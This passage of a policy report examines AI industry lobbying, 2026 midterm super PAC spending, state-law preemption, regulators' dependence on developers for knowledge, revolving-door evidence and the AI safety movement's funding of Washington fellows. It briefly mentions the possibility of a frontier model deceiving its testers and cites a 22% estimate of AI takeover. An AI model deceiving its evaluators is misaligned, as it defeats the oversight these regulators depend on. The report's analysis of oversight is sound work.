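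These figures don't show what the companies asked for, but the filings do list subjects. Anthropic's covered children's online safety, export controls and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and systems of safety oversight, among other things. Anthropic has also funded candidates who want stricter rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

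Wei and colleagues found that many companies that publicly supported regulation of general-purpose AI were much less supportive in private, and that the trade associations they belong to generally lobbied against any such rules. A company can therefore publicly call for regulation while its membership fees fund lobbying against it.

### Who paid for the midterm campaigns?

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 midterms, and people who run or invest in leading developers funded both.

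Leading the Future, a political network that started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network's largest named donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The article also reports that one affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A nonprofit in the network, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid for them.

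Public First wants stricter regulation. Its backers include Anthropic, the company's chief executive Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety. It says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Opponents of regulation did not easily outspend its supporters, because a developer and its chief executive helped fund the supporters. Olson's argument about small groups with large stakes would suggest a much wider gap. An alliance like this can leave the two sides with almost equal funding even if most companies in the industry oppose new rules.

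The money for Leading the Future came from Brockman, OpenAI's president, rather than from the company. In September he backed out of giving the network another $25 million, according to a New York Times report repeated in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars in 2025 to two super PACs of its own, according to Issue One (2025).

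Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis of election records by The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### What happened in the races

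The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's AI law, lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

| Race | Candidate | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Alex Bores | Leading the Future, $8 million against; Public First, $15 million for | Lost |
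| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary | Valerie Foushee | Public First, over $1.6 million for | Won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future and a linked committee, $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Montana 1st and North Carolina 1st | Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout, Republicans | Leading the Future, over $500,000 for | Both lost |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future, over $300,000 for, in the primaries | Won |
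| California House seat | Scott Wiener, Democrat | Public First, $3 million for | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Public First, for | Won |
| California House seat | Jimmy Gomez, Democrat | Guardrails Alliance, over $1 million against | Lost |

The table draws on NDTV Profit, Daily Caller News Foundation, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. NDTV Profit gives a lower figure for Graham, $4.1 million. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes industry-backed candidates, also spent against Flint.

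Bores's allies spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, although Miller and colleagues write that Big Tech's money buried him. The spending totals don't show what decided the race. Voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI, and attack ads may be more effective per dollar than positive ones. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

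In November, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit counted. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. Leading the Future's higher win rate overstates its relative success, because it put much of its money behind candidates in safe seats. It mostly lost the closer races, and Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

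Carson has an interest in that reading, and the candidates' party explains the results at least as well. Graham, Flint and Buckhout were Republicans in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, while Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by the same network, kept his seat. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including several Public First supported.

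Both networks had largely withdrawn from the general election by then. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. According to UA.News, Leading the Future explained that money does more in a primary, where it can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's views on AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change to a backlash in both parties. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. If industry money had started to embarrass the candidates it supported, an extra dollar could have lost them votes, which a simple contest model does not allow for.

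The main aim may have been intimidation rather than winning seats. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, said Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators into leaving AI safety alone. This is close to Stigler's idea that politicians go along with an industry because it can fund their replacements. Bores's defeat could serve as a warning even if the money didn't cause it. But Rutinel and Wiener both wrote major state AI laws and are going to Congress. Measuring intimidation would require finding bills that legislators decided not to introduce, which election results don't show.

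The donations to candidates in safe seats may matter more. Many of these new and returning members have little record on AI, and they will vote on whether federal law should override state laws.

### Should federal law override the states?

Leading the Future wants a single national framework that would override state AI laws, while its opponents want states to keep the right to set their own safeguards. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies pressing for a blanket override. Anthropic is not on the list, though the group doesn't present it as complete.

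A federal law can override state laws by setting a minimum that states may add to, or by setting the only permitted standard. The effect on the public then depends on how strict the federal standard is. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If Congress allowed 60 days and overrode California's rule, the state would learn about dangers later. If Congress required a report within five days, the public would gain, including people in states with no AI law.

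The companies' best argument for overriding state laws is the cost of compliance. Fifty different laws would mean fifty sets of forms and definitions, which would be harder for a startup to handle than for Google because it has fewer lawyers. This argument is stronger against laws that cover small companies than against laws that exempt them. New York's heaviest duties, for example, start at $500 million of annual revenue, so overriding them would mainly help companies that can afford to comply.

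President Trump signed an order limiting state regulation of AI in December 2025. Michael Beckel of Issue One said it was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants", according to Raw Story. Much of the industry did want the order, but Trump has also dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax that helps China, so he might have signed it without any lobbying. A presidential order also can't repeal a state law, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

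Preemption would meet the definition of corrosive capture if companies obtained a weak federal standard that replaced stronger state ones and left the public worse off. A strong federal standard that overrode state laws would not meet it. A company's support for preemption is therefore weak evidence of its motives unless the company also says what should replace the state laws.

### Do the leading companies want rules that protect them?

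In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced models are dangerous and need regulation and independent testing before release. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* describes several suspicions about why they said this.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, thinks the companies are building "a wall or a moat" with safety as the justification. But his argument is mostly about investors. If Anthropic and OpenAI look like the safest bets, they will find it easier to raise money and make deals with suppliers of computing power, and smaller competitors will find it harder. Even if Rolfes is right, this isn't regulatory capture, because it could happen without any new law.

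Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a safety advocacy organisation, has almost the opposite worry. He thinks the companies' talk uses up the political will for serious action, and he fears that nothing binding will happen. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared the same thing.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. This is some evidence of sincerity, since a company that asks for rules early can't be sure they will favour it. But a company that had long planned to benefit from regulation would also ask early. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. The pause is more convincing than a speech because it costs money, but OpenAI can end it at any time, which it couldn't do if a law required the pause.

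Campaign donations are a better test of whether strict rules protect the leading developers. If such rules did, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, should have welcomed them, but he gave $25 million to a network that opposes them. This is evidence against the theory that regulation protects all the leading developers from competition, though Brockman may disagree with his company or expect the rules to cost more than the protection is worth. Andreessen Horowitz fits the theory better. It invests in younger companies and has lobbied on open-source AI, so it would lose from rules that favoured established closed developers. Anthropic's support for Public First could reflect sincere concern about safety, a hope of hindering competitors, or both.

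The details of a bill matter more than the motives of the company that supports it. A bill that required testing for only the most advanced models would apply first to Anthropic and OpenAI, because they make those models. A smaller developer would pay nothing until its own models became as capable, and an exemption for companies with low revenue could delay its costs further.

Such exemptions solve only part of the problem, because they protect newcomers from the rule but discourage them from growing into serious competitors. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs $40 million a year and applies to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. A company with $490 million pays nothing. At $500 million it pays 8% of its revenue, while a company with $50 billion pays 0.08%. If the smaller company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $200 million of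 revenue to recover the compliance cost. A duty that increased in stages as revenue grew would reduce this effect.

Who tests the models also matters. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, said that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the government body that could provide it, and were instead planning to set their own terms and pick their own evaluators. His criticism runs against his employer's interest, because he now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab that has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and could gain from private testing. But he overstates the point about OpenAI, which by August had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. More money would help CAISI test models but would not give it the power to stop a release.

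According to Infobae, OpenAI has also lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can exchange information. Its representatives have said they talked to Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. Competitors are normally not allowed to agree to hold back their products, because customers would pay more for less. But if the companies are right about the danger, a joint pause could protect the public better than a race in which each is afraid to stop first.

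A pause that covered only the leading developers would give smaller ones time to catch up, so the leaders would have good reason to ask for it to cover everyone. Safety advocates would probably agree, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. A legislature could reduce the risk of abuse by limiting legal protection for the companies' talks to safety information, setting an end date and having a public body supervise the talks. Safety would not explain a request to discuss prices or customers as well.

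## Why do regulators depend on others for knowledge and staff?

A public body that supervised talks between developers about a joint pause would have to judge for itself how dangerous their models were, but it would depend on the developers for most of the facts. They build the models, keep the records and employ many of the people who can interpret them.

### Why does the developer know more?

Regulators know less about models than developers do, partly because they have less access to them. A developer studies a model for months while training it and can examine the weights and every earlier version. An outside tester usually gets a finished or nearly finished model for a short time. Under a Trump administration plan, described in an Axios report quoted by the technology news site Techdirt, developers may voluntarily submit new models to the federal government up to 30 days before release.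 The White House did not intend to publish its framework for evaluating them, so outsiders would struggle to tell how much the government could learn in that time.

Training records also help testers judge what a model can do. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill or whether the developer trained it to refuse. This matters because someone may find a way around the refusal. The developer can look up how the model behaved before that training.

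Developers also have far more examples of their models in use than outside testers do. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations. A tester who runs 5,000 conversations has only a 39% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.39), and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A developer that searches ten million logged conversations could find about a thousand examples.

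Running 30,000 tests is cheap when each is a short question, but if each is a long task that uses $50 of computing power, testing one version of one model for one kind of failure costs $1.5 million. A regulator that doubts a developer's account of how training changed a model can hardly afford to check it by repeating the training.

Leading AI developers can also offer an experienced researcher several times what a civil servant earns. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of about 34,000 current and former American bank regulators using their profiles on a professional networking site. More of them left for private jobs when the economy was doing well, and the better educated left sooner. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.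 AI developers are hiring during a boom, so an AI office should expect trouble keeping its best-qualified staff.

The law can narrow the gap between what developers and regulators know. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that such duties help with "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers in models that the regulator has no real access to. It adds that the duties' usefulness depends on what counts as a serious incident. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it interprets the term narrowly, the Office may never learn of incidents it might have considered serious.

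Another response is to accept that regulators know less than developers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that developers be responsible for working out adequate safety practices, while regulators work with them to gain expertise and information. It also warns regulators about capture by industry. The advice is sensible as long as regulators know so little, but a regulator that needs a developer's goodwill to do its work will find it harder to fine that developer.

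### Where can a regulator find its own experts?

A regulator can try to hire people who already have the knowledge, but few people have trained a frontier model. Nearly all of them learned how at a developer, because hardly anyone else can afford to train one.

Regulators could turn to universities instead, but academics usually work with smaller models or whatever access the companies offer, and some of their funding comes from the companies. Yew and Judge (2025) point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, and that Meta funds university work on evaluating models. Such grants don't oblige researchers to agree with the companies, but they may affect which questions the researchers study.

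The other main source of expertise and staff is safety nonprofits. They studied catastrophic risks from AI before most governments took an interest, so they had people ready to advise or join the testing offices that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Some of the movement's donors also pay for fellowships that place people in government.

Governments have better experts than any developer on some dangers. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies hold classified knowledge about nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, so a regulator can ask them whether a model's instructions for building a weapon or carrying out an attack would work. But nobody in those laboratories has comparable experience of how a frontier model might deceive its testers.

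Regulators' reliance on people from both developers and the AI safety movement draws complaints. Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, warn that regulators may be listening to the most visible voices in industry and academia instead of the "silent majority" of researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The visible voices they name are the AI safety movement and the AI ethics movement, which has raised alarms about harms such as bias. Goanta and colleagues want their own field to advise policymakers through a new area of research, so they have a stake in who gets heard. Their evidence, mostly open letters and meetings with officials, shows that the movements had access to regulators, but not that they changed any decision.

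*Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, blames industry instead. It treats the American safety institute's 2024 research agreements with developers as proof that the government had let "industry-centered expertise" lead. The agreements are weak evidence for this, because an office with no power to demand a model can test one only if the developer agrees, whatever its staff think of the company.

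### Do companies flood regulators with information?

Regulators also learn from what people send them. When an American federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it decides. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. The agency can't discard the material, and a small advocacy group lacks the resources to check it all. Wagner called this information capture, a term that also covers the influence a company gains by controlling what a regulator sees.

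In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the evidence in public comments on AI. They found 40 dockets in the official record of federal rulemaking that dealt mainly with AI and led to a government response. Each docket consisted of a proposed rule or a request for information, together with the comments on it. The dockets came from ten agencies and contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, near-copies from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664.

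The researchers marked the citations in about a hundred comments by hand, then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract citations from the whole collection. On the hand-marked comments, about four in five of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations present. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, using fixed rules, a second language model and their own reading. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length, organisation and docket.

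| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, most often websites. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

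This is good evidence that companies don't overwhelm agencies with more scientific references than anyone else can match. It is much weaker evidence against Wagner's theory, which is about volume, because comparing comments of equal length removes the advantage she described. By the study's estimates, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would cite about as many sources. Businesses also submitted 709 comments, more than any other group.

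The study counts citations, so it misses knowledge offered without one. A developer that describes an unpublished test of its own model may be telling the agency something nobody else knows without adding to the count. Companies can also leave the references to their trade associations, which cited far more legal and government sources than businesses did. And the business group includes every kind of company that commented, not only developers of frontier AI.

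Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options an agency can consider, because these groups cited every type of source more often. But a campaigner can cite many sources that all support the same position. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, and they treat the citation counts as indicators of a commenter's role, not direct measures of it.

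Their figures on self-citation, where an organisation cites its own work, are more worrying. 38 commenters, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. If repeatedly citing one's own research to officials is an attempt at information capture, many organisations outside industry attempted it too.

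None of this shows what the comments achieved, since many of the dockets have not produced a rule. The earlier studies on other subjects that Tran and colleagues review have mixed results. Some found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

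Goanta and colleagues report that businesses and their associations sent 52% of the 303 contributions the European Commission received on its proposed AI Act in 2021. Nongovernmental organisations sent 17%, and academic and research institutions sent 6%.

### Can safety research become an argument against rules?

Companies can also influence what officials believe about the state of knowledge. Yew and Judge argue that developers use safety evaluations in a circular way. A developer presents its tests as rigorous enough to support a voluntary commitment to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a set level of capability. But it also calls the science of testing "nascent" and therefore not ready to be the basis for binding law. Governments respond by supporting more research on testing, which makes the voluntary commitments seem more respectable.

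Both of the leading developers have described the science of evaluating AI risks as immature. OpenAI told the American government in 2023 that it was nascent. In 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, a stricter bill than the SB 53 it later enacted, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

The two claims are easier to reconcile than Yew and Judge suggest. A test can show convincingly that a model can do something dangerous, but failing to find danger proves much less. A company could therefore sensibly use tests to trigger extra safeguards and still doubt that a law should rely on them to certify a model as safe. But publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident doesn't require a mature science of testing, so a company that used the same argument against a law requiring either would deserve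 more suspicion.

Yew and Judge do not say that safety techniques fail to protect anyone, or that companies necessarily misdescribe them. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which does safety research, so they are not hostile outsiders. Most of their evidence on this point comes from companies' own submissions and policies, which show what the companies argued but not that a legislator changed course as a result.

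They also give an example where the outcome matched the request. In 2021, Google asked the EU to make clear that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts open-source systems, except high-risk ones. Many academics and small companies also use open-source software, so the match could have several explanations.

### Does the hope of a job make officials lenient?

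Theory makes two opposite predictions about the revolving door. An official who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, or she may be strict, since finding a serious flaw shows future employers her skill. She may even favour complicated rules, because companies will pay more for someone who understands them. Lucca and colleagues call the first idea "quid pro quo" and the last "regulatory schooling".

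Strong evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and the examiners to the law firms that later hired some of them. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. These estimates account for how generous each examiner was and how successful each firm was in general.

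To test whether examiners were seeking jobs or just favoured firms they admired and later joined, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer, where an examiner might also have hoped to work. Those firms got 6.2% to 11% more patents. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left the patent office also favoured firms near their old universities, but those who stayed did not.

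This seems to have harmed the public, because patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that examiners and firms need not have struck a bargain, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. They also decline to recommend banning examiners from taking these jobs, because a ban could deter talented people from becoming examiners.

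The study of bank regulators suggests the opposite. If officials traded leniency for jobs, fewer should leave for the private sector when enforcement is strict. Lucca and colleagues compared staff movements with the most severe formal actions against banks, such as suspensions of deposit insurance. They found that more people left when enforcement was intense, and even more joined. This fits regulatory schooling better than quid pro quo, though they admit that the test is somewhat naive and could miss favours in individual cases.

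Evidence from other agencies is just as divided. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) observes that researchers reach different conclusions depending on the agency they study. A 1986 study cited by Lucca and colleagues found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry they regulated voted in its favour more often during their last year. But research on the Securities and Exchange Commission, cited by Tabakovic and Wollmann, found that law firms defending the agency's targets tended to hire its harsher prosecutors.

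Investors appear to value former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* looked at American financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. The firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day of the announcement, or $60 million for a firm worth $10 billion. Other changes of top executives brought no such gain on average. We can't tell from the rise alone whether investors were pleased about the expertise or about the prospect of favours.

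The patent and banking studies may both be right, because they measured different things. A patent examiner decides one firm's application at a time, with little effective supervision, and the examiner and the firm know each other's names. The banking study used formal actions, which are public, and compared whole agencies and states. A tester at an AI office is in some ways more like the examiner, because she judges a particular company's model and only a few companies could offer her a similar job.

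Keeping a regulator's reports secret could make the employee who writes them more lenient. Suppose, with invented figures, that she earns $150,000 a year and that any of five developers would pay her $600,000. If a lenient report on one developer's model raises her chance of a job there by five percentage points, it is worth $22,500 a year to her in expected pay. If a tough report impresses the other four and raises her chance of a job at each by two points, it is worth $36,000. But the other four must be able to read the report to be impressed by it, so if the regulator keeps it secret, she gains more by being lenient. Yew and Judge note that Britain's institute often doesn't publish its findings, which it says is for reasons of security and intellectual property.

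A tester who hopes to join a safety nonprofit is instead tempted to make her findings sound alarming. The nonprofit probably can't match a developer's salary, so the financial incentive is weaker, but the work itself may make up for that if she believes in the cause.

### Who has moved?

People have already moved between the testing offices, the developers and the safety nonprofits, and politicians have joined AI companies too.

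| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | The British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Britain's institute | 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit | US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Conrad Stosz | CAISI, the US institute's successor | Transluce, an evaluation lab | By 2026 |
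| Cédric O | French minister for digital affairs until 2022 | Mistral, a French developer, as adviser and shareholder | 2023 |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until 2024 | Anthropic and Microsoft, as adviser | October 2025 |

The people who moved into government brought skills that the offices could hardly have found elsewhere. Irving, for example, had worked on AI safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The moves out of government raise the question of whether the prospect of a job had affected anyone's earlier decisions. Sunak set up the British institute as prime minister and became an adviser to Anthropic two years later, more than a year after leaving office, so the prospect of that job probably doesn't explain why he set up the institute.

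O's case is more awkward. In 2023, as an adviser to Mistral, he argued against strict rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, and the French government he had recently left took a similar position in the negotiations. But France also had an ordinary political reason to protect a promising French company. To show that O's connections mattered, one would need evidence, such as drafts or meeting records, that the government changed its position after he intervened.

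These are prominent people whose moves made the news, so we can't tell from their cases how common such moves are or which camp gains more. A researcher could find out by collecting the career histories of everyone who has worked at the testing offices, as Lucca and colleagues did for bank regulators.

She would then have to decide which side each person belongs to, and Christiano would be hard to classify. Judging by his work history, he came from industry. He led work on making language models safe at OpenAI until 2021. He also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which helped make ChatGPT a success. Until April 2024 he was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board.

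But he also founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, and METR began as a team there. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Judging by this record and his last full-time employer, he came from the safety movement, but someone who counted any past tie to a developer would place him in industry.

His job at the American institute was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security. A better way to judge his influence would be to ask how those tests would have differed under someone else. Even that might not show whether he helped developers or the safety movement, since a demanding test could please campaigners and also suit a large developer that has the resources to pass it.

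### Influence without payment

Officials may come to agree with a group without wanting a job from it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture in his chapter *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). According to the online publication ProMarket, he argued that the financial sector seems to have won over federal agencies before the 2008 crisis partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public. He thought regulators were more likely to adopt a position when it came from people they saw as members of their own group, people of higher status or people they knew socially.

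A tester at an AI regulator who previously spent five years at a developer may find her former colleagues' explanations more natural than a campaigner's. Another who came from a safety nonprofit may take for granted that catastrophe is the risk that matters and give less thought to discrimination or fraud. Both may be acting in good faith. Wei and colleagues add that companies can create such social ties or take advantage of existing ones.

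Cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that the difficulty was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology", where officials act on their own views of the world. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. Data on social ties, such as how many regulators' children share a school with lobbyists' children, are also hard to find.

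An experiment could help show whether a source's status influences regulators. A researcher could give officials the same technical memo, telling half that a famous developer wrote it and half that an unknown university did. If 60% of the first group accepted its conclusions and only 40% of the second did, status would account for some of that acceptance. Putting a safety nonprofit's name on the memo would test for influence from the AI safety movement. With 200 officials, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 20 would be convincing. With 40 officials, the typical chance gap would be about 15 points, and the researcher would need to repeat the experiment with many memos.

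Some deference to a famous developer would be reasonable, because its staff probably know more about its models. The memo should therefore contain an error that a careful reader could catch. If officials missed the error more often when the memo carried the famous developer's name, their deference would be making them worse at their job.

Timing would help to distinguish cultural capture from ideology. If an official became less worried about a danger after a year of working closely with developers, and no new evidence had appeared, the contact is a plausible cause. If another official had worried about AI catastrophe for a decade before the office hired her, her new colleagues can't have caused that worry, and an investigation should look at how the office chose her.

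## How much influence does the AI safety movement have on government?

Some outside organisations pay the salaries of AI specialists who work in congressional offices. Donors to the AI safety movement fund one of the best-known programmes of this kind in Washington, as well as think tanks and campaign groups that supply officials with research, expert witnesses and draft laws.

### Where the money goes

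The movement's largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give mainly through Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It is close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. The reports of the gifts below, all made by the couple's organisations, come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* and Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

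| Recipient | Work | Gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Think tank | $55 million before its launch in 2019; $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND | Think tank | $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity, both in 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy | $5.2 million in 2022 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Fellowships in government and think tanks | $2.9 million to start; $11.8 million in 2023 |
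| Redwood Research | Technical safety research | $36 million |

Only some of this money goes toward influencing government. CSET studies computer chips and biotechnology as well as AI, and Redwood mostly does technical work. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson, in a column for Townhall, puts Moskovitz's spending on AI safety advocacy at more than $1 billion, but he gives no breakdown, so the figure may include research.

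Funding for AI policy could soon grow substantially. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to Stan. Most of that would presumably go to other causes, but if 1% went to AI policy, that would be $400 million a year, about three times what lobbying firms earned from AI work in 2025.

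*Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, argues that effective altruists increasingly help only each other. If that is right, the movement has a larger material stake in regulation than its ideals suggest, because a new agency would need the kind of experts the movement's grants support.

### Is the movement outspending industry?

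Public spending data can't show how much influence the movement has. Federal lobbying reports leave out grants to think tanks and universities, which receive most of the movement's known money, so comparing only registered lobbying would understate its power. Comparing CSET's $97 million with the $5.9 million that Meta spent on lobbying in one quarter would greatly overstate it, because Meta's figure covers only lobbying.

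A fair comparison would set the AI safety movement's spending against companies' spending separately for each category, including lobbyists and grants for AI policy research. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest is for election spending, which was nearly equal on the two sides in 2026, although Anthropic supplied part of the money on the side that wanted stricter rules.

Headcounts have the same problem. The Washington Examiner counted 15 fellows that Horizon had placed in congressional offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. Six large technology companies had 324 lobbyists in one quarter of 2026. But those lobbyists don't work only on AI, and they have to ask for a meeting, while a fellow works in the office every day and may help write bills.

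### What did Politico find in 2023?

Politico published the best-known account of the fellowships in October 2023. It reported that Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

The fellows worked for senators who were central to AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

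Politico also reported that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a draft law with a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in another policy network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not yet final. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI. Mitt Romney, then a senator, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

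The critics Politico interviewed drew conclusions that went beyond these facts. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would lead Congress to neglect bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench a few leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties. Tim Stretton of POGO went furthest, calling the fellows staffers whom the AI industry was inserting into Congress.

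Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said his organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He denied that money motivated its work, and argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies most and so help smaller ones.

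Part of Horizon's reply is in tension with an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, according to which the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. Applicants did not need to hold any particular worldview, according to the same document, but a programme can attract like-minded people without rejecting anyone else.

Stretton's charge is weaker. Politico identified only one fellow who had come directly from a developer. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had also publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", so licensing would have been an odd policy for the fellows to choose if they were promoting Anthropic's agenda.

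The article showed that people with the same funder had access to important offices, but it did not trace any provision of a bill to a fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing, and Congress never passed a licensing law. Other offices said that permanent staff directed their fellows' work.

### What later accounts add

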